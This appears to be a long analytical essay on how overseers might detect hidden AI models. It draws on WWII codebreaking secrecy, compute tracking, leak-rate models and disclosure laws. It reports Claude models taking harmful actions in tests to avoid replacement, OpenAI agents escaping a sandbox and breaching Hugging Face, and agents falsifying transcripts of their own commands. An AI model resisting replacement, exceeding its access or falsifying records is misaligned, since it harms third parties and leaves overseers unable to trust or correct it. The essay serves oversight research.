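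Sealed hardware could prevent usable copies of a model from existing outside approved machines. The developer would encrypt the weights so that only particular chips could read them, and those chips would never release the key. *AI Security Priorities* proposes such hardware-enforced protection, mainly against theft, and calls securing weights against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. If the protection worked, destroying the keys would make every encrypted copy useless. An overseer would still have to trust the hardware and know that nobody had saved an unencrypted copy during training.

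Logs are the closest equivalent to South Africa's plant records. A computer system can record whenever someone reads, moves or copies a large file, and can link the entries so that later changes are obvious. Inspectors could compare the log with network traffic and storage records, so a false account would have to match all three. But the log would not cover machines that were not connected to it, and unlike the inspectors in South Africa, an auditor would have no physical total to check it against.

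### Keeping retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of any model it used significantly within the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons for preserving retired models. Some users value particular models, and researchers may want to study them later. Some Claude models had taken harmful actions in fictional test scenarios to avoid replacement, and Anthropic hoped they would find retirement less concerning if it were not permanent. The most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences about what happens to them.

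Anthropic described this as a small, low-cost step, which is consistent with storing weights being cheaper than running them. It does not keep every old model available, because the cost grows with each model it serves. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

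None of the four reasons concerns oversight, but the promise could still help an overseer. If the weights survive, investigators can test the model again years later with better methods and check what the developer said about it at the time. Nobody could do that with Colossus once GCHQ had dismantled the last machine. The promise also covers some models that the public has never seen, which makes "we deleted it" a much less acceptable answer to questions about them.

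Old weights may be hard to use if the software and chips they depend on no longer exist. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that occasionally restarting a model would cost more if its software was difficult to reinstall. Bill Marshall had a similar problem at GCHQ when he maintained one of the last Colossi without a detailed handbook. To be useful to an investigator, an archive would need to include the software, test results and instructions as well as the weights.

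A preserved model can also be stolen, and it keeps its capability after retirement. Anthropic's promise to preserve models does not cover those it trained but barely used. The promise is voluntary and gives no outside body a right to see the archive or check that it is complete.

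## The traces a hidden system leaves

Outsiders have a better chance of discovering a hidden AI model while its owner is still building or using it, because a deleted file leaves an inspector almost nothing to count. Before then, outsiders can look for traces such as the chips and electricity the model needs, an accident, or a result that nobody could have produced without it.

### What officials thought historians would notice

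Officials in 1945 feared that the speed of Allied reactions would reveal the wartime codebreaking to historians who compared German and British papers. According to Aldrich, they thought the North African campaign alone might reveal it. A careful reader who compared Field Marshal Rommel's moves with General Montgomery's responses would conclude that the British had been reading Axis messages.

One well-timed attack proves little, because commanders are sometimes lucky, but the evidence accumulates with each further one. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the other side has broken the ciphers, and each well-timed attack is twice as likely if it has. Each attack then doubles the odds. After seven, they are 128 to 100, a probability of about 56 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a source commanders use every day is much harder to hide than one they use twice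 a year.

Disguise works by giving the observer another explanation for each success. If a visible reconnaissance flight comes before every attack, a successful attack may be only 1.1 times as likely with codebreaking as without it. Seven successful attacks would then raise the observer's odds that codebreaking is in use from 1:100 to only about 2:100.

Ultra became public through insiders' books rather than through a comparison of this kind. The official historians, who had the best access to both sets of papers, had promised to stay silent. Aldrich writes that two naval historians, Stephen Roskill and Arthur Marder, reportedly raged against the restrictions but accepted them.

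### Disguising Ultra

British and American forces in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East followed the same rules on Ultra from 1 April 1944. *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* reprints these rules. It is a formerly top-secret study for USCIB, the board that supervised American communications intelligence (COMINT).

A commander who acted on Ultra had to disguise the action so that the enemy could not trace it to Ultra alone. He could attack a specific ship or position that Ultra had revealed only if there had also been air or land reconnaissance. Orders to units that did not know about Ultra could not give the exact time or place of a German operation, and pilots heard only details that another source might have supplied. Commanders could not put the source at any risk for "momentary tactical advantage".

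Intelligence staff could also credit the information to someone else, such as a prisoner, a deserter or an invented secret agent, or find a less secret source that supported the same conclusion. Late in the war, Allied radio monitoring showed that ordinary German fighters were in the air whenever the new jets flew, but not why. The Allies learned from Ultra that the fighters were guarding the jets' airfields during take-off and landing. The staff of the US Ninth Air Force could then issue this explanation as a guess based on the radio traffic.

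Sometimes no disguise was necessary. When Allied aircraft were already attacking villages behind the front every day, the next target list could include a village where a German division was assembling, and that attack would look much like the others.

In the Atlantic, the US Navy gave its commanders at sea estimates of German submarines' positions that supposedly came from direction-finding, which locates a radio transmitter by taking bearings on it from several places. The Germans noticed that something was wrong, but according to USCIB they mistakenly concluded that the Allies had a new or greatly improved long-range detection device.

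Hiding the source of intelligence could keep people from using it well. Early in the war, Britain passed off its best decrypts as reports from secret agents. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, recalled that some recipients guessed the real source and sometimes used the information carelessly, since nobody could give them rules for handling a source they were not supposed to know about. Others threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels". In a worse case, the American inquiry into Pearl Harbor found that officials had guarded the secret of the broken Japanese codes so closely that many policymakers in Washington never saw what the messages said.

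The arrangements for handling Ultra could also leave a trace. American officers in southern Germany and eastern France kept Ultra from the French officers attached to their headquarters, but could not hide the locked room or the generals' daily visits to it. The American in charge thought one French major had "a rather shrewd idea" of what was going on but was too much of a gentleman to ask.

Every use of a secret capability gives outsiders more evidence of it. Disguising the use leaves less evidence but takes time and reduces the benefit. The owner can avoid almost all risk of discovery by never using the capability, but then gains nothing from having it.

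USCIB judged that the wartime rules had protected the source while allowing the fullest use of it. Its members had an interest in reaching that verdict, but the Germans kept using Tunny until the end of the war. Colossus had further protection because even someone who inferred from Allied decisions that Britain was reading German messages would have had no particular reason to suspect an electronic machine.

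### Results from unreleased models

AI developers have revealed much of what their unreleased models can do by publishing the models' results. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that the points where a certain function equals zero follow a simple pattern, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 per cent of the points, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent.

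The full proof came three months later. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude late on Sunday 15 November. He asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, because the company was about to go public. Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday, and Alpöge announced the proof on Friday.

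For five days, a company selling shares to the public had evidence of a remarkable new ability that investors didn't know about. The delay was short, and Alpöge may have needed some of it to check the work, but it shows that the owner of an unreleased model can choose when outsiders learn from its results.

*Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge published millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Outsiders can therefore confirm the result without access to the model. But they still have to rely on Alpöge's account of how much of the work Claude did. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

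OpenAI had already solved another famous problem with an unreleased model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that, under the standard equations of fluid motion, speeds can grow without limit in a finite time. The company said the model was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its best-known recent model, and had been in training since 28 August. The agents finished the proof on 5 September, and OpenAI published it on 8 September, so the public learned of the model within eleven days of the start of its training.

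About 10,000 agents worked on the proof at once for about 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Rivals and overseers could therefore learn something about the model's running costs, as well as its ability, from the announcement.

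A result like this sets a minimum for what a model can do under the conditions in which it worked. It doesn't show how often the model fails, or what it could do in biology or hacking. OpenAI's staff also helped by collecting useful ideas from different groups of agents and passing them on. They moved agents away from the other prize problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so the announcement doesn't show how close the model was to solving those.

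OpenAI said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and that it had started the project after hearing a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The rumour was about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, on a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI had believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, so even a leading AI company with good contacts drew the wrong conclusion from a secondhand trace.

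Overseers can also learn more from a hidden model's use in mathematics than in most other fields, because a proof earns its author credit only once it is public. A company that used a hidden model to speed up its own research would have no similar reason to announce it. Outsiders might notice that its products were improving unusually fast, but they could attribute this to more chips or better staff, much as the Germans blamed a detection device for their submarine losses.

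### The Hugging Face break-in

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed an unreleased model by accident. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards off, on computers that were not supposed to have general internet access. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

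| Date in 2026 | What happened or became known |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 11–12 July | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and other credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement and mentioned an unreleased model |
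| 28 July | OpenAI said it had never intended to release that model |

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first, without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that someone might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or used a model that anyone can download. The main attacker was actually a research model that existed only inside OpenAI. Hugging Face could work out what the attacker had done from more than 17,000 recorded events, but those records did not identify the model.

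When OpenAI (2026) came forward five days later, it named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Most readers would have taken "pre-release" to mean that the company planned to release the second model. A week later, OpenAI corrected that impression by calling the model an internal research prototype. The company had also shut it down, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

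OpenAI invited in three outside investigators, who spent six days there and studied more than a thousand transcripts, mostly from the week of the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) confirmed that a "highly-persistent internal model" had taken part. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It withheld some figures and limited how much of the models' reasoning they could quote, but the investigators said the removals did not affect their conclusions, except in cases they noted.

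The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and said this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their main findings. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

Some agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. If a model can alter the record of its own actions, an overseer needs other records to compare that record with, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

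Outsiders learned of the model because its agents broke into someone else's computers. A week earlier, on 4 July, the agents' activity had knocked out an internal OpenAI server. The company opened a security investigation the next day, but its leaders did not yet understand how widely the agents were communicating. Only staff could see the traces of the outage, and nobody outside the company heard about it at the time.

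### Chips, electricity and buildings

Someone planning an international agreement to limit AI cannot wait for accidents or published proofs. Most recent work on enforcing such agreements therefore focuses on detecting the physical resources that a large project needs. These are usually measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, or the equivalent number of other chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts about 20.2 million AI chips made so far, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

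The limit is loose because a million chips, though only 5 per cent of the total, is ten times the number at a site that would be difficult to hide, according to the same study. Inspectors in South Africa had a similar problem with uranium, because a small percentage error in a large stock could hide enough material for several bombs. The missing chips are probably spread among many small owners, but nobody can tell that from the count alone.

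Electricity use is a second way to detect a hidden system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s and their servers draw about 130 megawatts. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would need about 13 megawatts and 1,000 would need about 1.3. Analysts can look for a large unexplained load on the power grid, or for a generator with no obvious customer. The paper warns that some naval reactors can already produce low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power a covert site without using the grid.

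*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds several sources of evidence. Satellite and infrared images could show unexplained buildings or heat, and suppliers' records could show who bought the specialised equipment that data centres need besides chips. Local news and social media posts sometimes reveal a construction site. The study also borrows a practice from nuclear inspectors, who compare a building with its declared design to check for hidden rooms.

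*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a government could hide undeclared computers, or "dark compute", on the seabed. The idea had circulated as a possible loophole, but nobody had seriously examined whether others could detect such a site from its heat, noise or appearance. It was also unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

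Spending also leaves a trace. Renting 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips for 90 days, at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour, would cost about $1.6 billion. A company with outside shareholders and auditors would struggle to leave that out of its accounts. A government could put it in a secret budget, though the sum is more than twice the reported cost of Zircon, the satellite Britain allegedly hid from legislators.

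Hiring may also reveal a project, since relatively few people know how to train a frontier model. *How to Catch a GPU* lists monitoring where AI researchers work as one detection method and recommends whistleblower programmes as a further check.

Most of the estimates in *How to Catch a GPU* assume that nobody is deliberately hiding the site. If someone is, the paper considers a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to hide but does not rule it out. The real odds depend on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining their methods, and they don't publish that information.

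### The chance of detection

Several weak methods together can give a good chance of detection. Suppose an overseer uses satellite images, grid data, chip records, suppliers' records and human sources, and each has a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site in any year. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.33. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore:

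1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67 per cent

The chance of detection rises to 89 per cent over two years. But a hidden model may matter most in its first few months, while it is still ahead of everyone else's. If the chance of detection is spread evenly over the year, it is only about 24 per cent in the first three months.

The methods are unlikely to be independent. Putting a site underground could hide it from both ordinary and infrared satellite images, and a smuggler who avoids the chip records will probably avoid the suppliers' records too. We can model this simply by supposing that half of all hidden projects are careful and half are careless. Each method still finds 20 per cent of projects on average, but it finds a much larger share of the careless ones.

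| Yearly chance for each method | Found within one year | Found within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every project, all independent | 67% | 89% |
| 5% if careful, 35% if careless | 56% | 69% |
| 0% if careful, 40% if careless | 46% | 50% |
| 20%, but all five succeed or fail together | 20% | 36% |

In the third row, the overseer finds nearly all the careless projects within two years but never finds a careful one. A sixth method of the same kind would hardly help. The overseer would do better to add a different kind, such as a source inside the project, who could report an underground site as easily as a visible one.

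All these percentages are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real ones. We can't estimate them from Britain's secrecy about Colossus, partly because historians know only about the secrets that came out.

An overseer also has to deal with false alarms. The 2025 study of verification mechanisms cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low now. Suppose one of the 500 is a covert AI site, and a detection method has an 80 per cent chance of flagging it but also flags 2 per cent of the innocent sites. The method will flag about ten innocent sites, so each flagged site has only about a 7 per cent chance of being the covert one. The overseer still needs site visits or other evidence to identify it.

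### What a data centre does not reveal

Finding a data centre does not show what its owner trained there. The same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers, or do scientific calculations. Power use may hint at the type of work, but it cannot show whether the finished model is good at chemistry.

Much of the research on detection is about secret sites, usually belonging to states. A company that wanted to hide a model from a regulator could instead train it in a data centre that everyone already knew about. OpenAI trained the model behind the Hugging Face attack on its ordinary research systems, so an overseer would have learned nothing about the model from a satellite photograph of the building.

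Important uses can also be too small for a power company to notice. Before the Navier–Stokes proof, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents spent about 50 hours solving the related problem for fluids without viscosity. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for the Navier–Stokes proof. If each agent-hour cost the same, and the "millions of dollars" spent on the Navier–Stokes proof means between two and nine million, the smaller result cost roughly $10,000 to $50,000.

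Even an accurate measure of a model's size can mislead an inspector about its capability. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but had earlier called it even more capable. An inspector who judged the two models by size would have expected similar performance, and would have had to test them to discover the difference.

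## How long people keep such a secret

Someone inside a project can tell an overseer things that can't be learned from satellite images or electricity bills. The people who knew about Colossus published nothing on it for twenty-five years, which suggests that a project's owner can rely on its staff to stay quiet for as long as secrecy matters. Whether AI staff would also stay quiet depends on why the British staff did.

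### Why the British staff stayed silent

The Official Secrets Act covered everyone at Bletchley Park. Section 2 of the 1911 Act made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to pass on official information without permission. That section was still in force when veterans began to talk in the 1970s, so fear of prosecution can't fully explain their earlier silence.

Compartmentalization probably mattered at least as much. Brian Randell told Computer Weekly that staff never discussed work in the cafeteria and that few knew what happened outside their own small group. A Wren who spent the war loading paper tapes could have told a newspaper little more than that. By the time the government let Randell interview the project's leaders, they had no diaries or paperwork to consult and had trouble remembering even the order of events.

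The staff had also become used to keeping quiet during a war in which a careless remark could get people killed. Few would have had a moral reason to expose a machine that had helped defeat Hitler.

Most of them had little to gain by talking, either. A Post Office engineer could not take his experience of Tunny to a rival firm, because no company was in the business of breaking teleprinter ciphers. People with more exciting stories and better connections had more to gain, and they were the first to test the secrecy rules.

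### The insiders who talked

Aldrich finds that well-placed insiders did more to break Britain's wartime secrecy than journalists or historians. An early example was Duff Cooper, a former minister in Churchill's government. In 1950 he published a thinly disguised novel about Operation Mincemeat, in which British intelligence left a corpse carrying false invasion plans off the coast of Spain. Officials had warned him not to publish, and they investigated afterwards but took no action. Aldrich thinks nobody was ever going to prosecute a member of Churchill's circle.

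Ewen Montagu, the naval intelligence officer who had overseen the operation, was furious because he was under orders to deny everything when newspapers rang. He pressed the government either to prosecute Cooper or to let him publish too. The government gave way in March 1951. Montagu contacted *Life* magazine, which offered him between $2,500 and $3,000, and he held out for more. His book, *The Man Who Never Was*, appeared in 1953 without any mention of Ultra.

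The next big breach came almost twenty years later, in 1972, when J. C. Masterman published his account of wartime deception. Masterman, an Oxford historian, had run the committee that controlled it, and the security services threatened to prosecute him if he published. The decision went to the foreign secretary, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, a former student of Masterman's, who refused to "lock up the best amateur spin bowler in England". Winterbotham's book on Ultra came out two years after Masterman's.

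These cases fit Aldrich's conclusion well, but they are about deception. Colossus became public through Jack Good and Donald Michie, who were insiders but had no ministers to protect them, and through Randell, an outsider. Aldrich also thinks the journalist Anthony Cave Brown had probably uncovered Ultra before Winterbotham's book appeared. Outsiders could therefore discover a lot, though even Cave Brown relied partly on the private papers of retired generals.

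Earlier breaches also made later ones easier. Montagu used Cooper's book to get permission for his own, and the security services opposed Masterman because they feared that one disclosure would lead to another.

### Secrets that allies held

The United States disclosed part of the codebreaking secret within months of the war's end. Congress began public hearings on Pearl Harbor in November 1945, and they revealed Magic, the American name for intelligence from Japan's diplomatic ciphers. In December the inquiry released a 1944 letter in which General George Marshall asked Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, not to mention the broken codes during the campaign. Marshall also wrote that the Americans had broken German codes as well as Japanese ones.

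Poland and France also had a part in breaking Enigma. Polish mathematicians broke the machine in the 1930s and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. Władysław Kozaczuk, a Polish military historian, described the Polish work in a 1967 book. In 1973 Gustave Bertrand, a retired French intelligence officer who had supplied the Poles with stolen German documents, published an account of his own. According to Aldrich, British officials had concluded by then that others would soon uncover the secret whatever Britain did.

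None of these disclosures mentioned Colossus, which fewer foreigners knew about. But they show how little control Britain had over people who had no duty to obey it and wanted credit for their own country. An AI developer has similar partners, including cloud companies, chip suppliers and outside testers. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public report of the attack by OpenAI's agents.

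### The Grimes model

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Grimes tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out long ago.

Suppose N people know a secret, and each has the same small chance, p, of giving it away in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is:

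φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Grimes treats φ as a constant yearly rate of exposure, so the chance that the secret survives for t years is e^(−tφ), where e is about 2.718.

Estimating p is the hard part. To do so, Grimes took three scandals that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had reached at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI.

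| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For 10,000 people, φ is then about 0.040, and the chance of keeping a secret for thirty years is e^(−30 × 0.040), or 30 per cent. For 1,000 people over three years, the chance is 99 per cent.

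The same calculation gives very different results with the lowest and highest of the three rates. The second row uses the 325 people in Newman's section in April 1945 and the twenty-five years before Good's first hint in print.

| People | Time | Chance of survival at the lowest rate | Chance at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 years | 30% | Almost zero |
| 325 | 25 years | 97% | 15% |
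| 1,000 | 3 years | 99% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 6 months | 99.8% | 90% |

On these figures the silence about Colossus was either what we should expect or a considerable surprise.

### Errors in the model

In the original paper, Grimes also modelled groups that shrink as their members die, but he mistakenly used a formula that is valid only when the rate of exposure stays constant. As a result, some of his curves showed a secret becoming less likely to have already come out as time passed, which is impossible. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life.

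*Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published five weeks after the paper, fixed the formula by adding up the changing rate over the whole period. The results for groups of constant size did not change, so the worked numbers above still hold. Those numbers suit Colossus fairly well because many of its operators were young. By the paper's mortality formula, about 93 per cent of people aged 20 in 1945 would still have been alive in 1975.

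The formula also uses φ as the yearly rate, and because φ is a probability, it can never exceed 1, however many people know the secret. Even if the entire human race were in on a conspiracy, the formula would give it a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. Using p × N as the yearly rate removes this ceiling. This changes the result little for small groups (the 30 per cent above becomes 29), but a lot when the group is large or leaks are common.

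### Where the leak rate comes from

The more serious objections concern p. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes could only study secrets that had come out. If many never do, the true rate is lower than his cases suggest. He also had only three estimates, one of which is about sixty times the lowest. The journal's editor replied to similar complaints that three estimates were better than none, which is true but doesn't make them reliable.

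Another problem has the opposite effect. To get a minimum rate, Grimes deliberately counted all 30,000 NSA staff as keepers of the PRISM secret, although most of them probably knew nothing about it. If only 1,000 knew, the rate per person would be thirty times higher. A rate based on whole organisations should be applied to the headcount of a whole organisation. The 97 per cent for Newman's section is therefore too high, because it applies a rate averaged over a whole organisation to a count of people who worked directly on the secret.

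Another assumption of the model is that one leak is enough to end a secret. Hagen gives several examples of apparent confessions that established nothing because outsiders could not tell whether to believe them. Few people in Britain noticed Kozaczuk's book. When John Cairncross leaked Tunny decrypts to Moscow in 1943, the secret remained intact for everyone else.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reuses the earlier leak rate and describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that past events do not affect the chance of a leak tomorrow. The British case looks very different, because Colossus stayed out of print for twenty-five years and then most of the story came out in seven, as each disclosure made the next one safer.

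Motive may matter more than any of this. In all three of Grimes's cases, the person who exposed the secret thought something wrong was going on. The Colossus staff had no comparable grievance. If that is why they stayed silent, Colossus is a poor guide to how long people would keep a secret that some of them think is dangerous.

### Would AI staff stay silent?

Some AI staff think their work is dangerous and say so in public. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and posted a resignation letter that drew more than 100 million views within days (The News International, *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Members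 of Congress soon called for new rules.

A warning of this kind shows how quickly an insider can now find an audience without a publisher, a minister or a friendly historian, although it is not a leak and need not reveal any hidden capability.

Unlike Bletchley Park's staff, AI researchers can also work for their employer's competitors, as Coxon's career illustrates. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar people from joining a rival. Trade-secret law still forbids researchers to take documents or pass on confidential methods, but they will remember which ideas worked. If a company hides a model from its regulator, a rival may hear about it before the regulator does, and may prefer to copy the idea quietly.

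Far more people talk to reporters than Grimes's lowest rate, 4 in a million per person per year, would predict. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 10,000 staff between them, that rate would produce one leak about every twenty-four years. But more than two dozen people discussed the companies' unreleased models for a single article in November 2026.

If those had all been employees, and the only ones to talk that year, the rate would be about 2,400 in a million, or nearly 600 times Grimes's figure. Taking p × N as the yearly rate, a secret known to 1,000 such people would have about a 30 per cent chance of lasting six months, and one known to 50 would have a 94 per cent chance. The headcount is invented, some of the sources may have worked elsewhere, and people talk more freely about a model whose existence is already public. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer would need a small, closed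 team to keep such a secret for long.

### Contracts and whistleblower law

AI companies use confidentiality agreements much as Britain used the Official Secrets Act, though the penalty is usually financial rather than prison. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the terms after they became public.

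A 2016 federal statute protects American employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of the law, even if they signed a confidentiality agreement. This doesn't help much if hiding the model broke no law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

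The California protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who came across a hidden model might have to rely on older laws. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or private testing organisations.

The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Staff on a secret government project would usually have fewer options. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 does not allow intelligence officers to argue in their defence that a disclosure was in the public interest.

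### The OpenAI dismissals

The line between cooperation and leaking can be unclear, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was or who had received it.

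The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, replied with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

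OpenAI denied this on 9 October, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that its work required a high degree of trust.

Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive material even when it goes to a safety group. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who was right. The researchers said they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed may have fewer of them, and an evaluator with no legal power to demand answers would then learn less.

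The three published their account within about a week of being dismissed, and people who had never heard of them learned that OpenAI's staff and METR had been exchanging information the company considered sensitive.

### When someone else builds it

A capability can stop being exclusive even if nobody reveals it. ENIAC's designers, who knew nothing of Colossus, unveiled their machine in February 1946, two years after the first Colossus began operating and twenty-four years before Good's hint.

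In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, invented a way to encrypt messages with a key that anyone may know. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found essentially the same method in 1977, and it became a basis of internet security. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997, but it was alone in having the method for only the first four of those twenty-four years.

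Frontier AI developers have much less time. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Such estimates seem rough, because the two figures differ even though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The estimates are also about a year old, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 achieved near-frontier results in July 2026, which suggests that the followers have stayed close.

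Individual capabilities can spread at a similar speed. Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend in exploiting software flaws, for example, would have run out by about November 2026.

These comparisons mostly involve models that people outside the company can use, so they leave out any lead a developer has built up in private. A hidden model may also keep its lead longer than a released one, because rivals can't distil it. But a rumour may be enough to prompt rivals to start work, as the mistaken one about Navier–Stokes prompted OpenAI.

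At Grimes's lowest rate, 1,000 people would almost certainly keep a secret for six months, and they would probably do so even at his highest. By then a competitor might well have the same capability. That would give an overseer something to test and a reason to ask the leading developers how long they had been able to do the same. The overseer still could not infer that the first company had been hiding anything, just as nobody could infer from ENIAC that Colossus existed.

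## What companies and states must tell overseers

A developer's silence about an unreleased model is concealment only if an overseer is entitled to know about the model. By December 2026 a few laws gave overseers some right to information about such models. The main ones were California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, which was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

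| Law | Who has the main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same companies | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

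Legislators wrote all three laws mainly for public models, so the duties that apply before a release are much more limited than the table suggests.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the law that also protects some whistleblowers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ of these a second and might manage 40 per cent of that in a real training run. A site with 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in:

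10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment but no sales could train a frontier model without counting as large. It would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not face the Act's penalties, which apply only to large developers.

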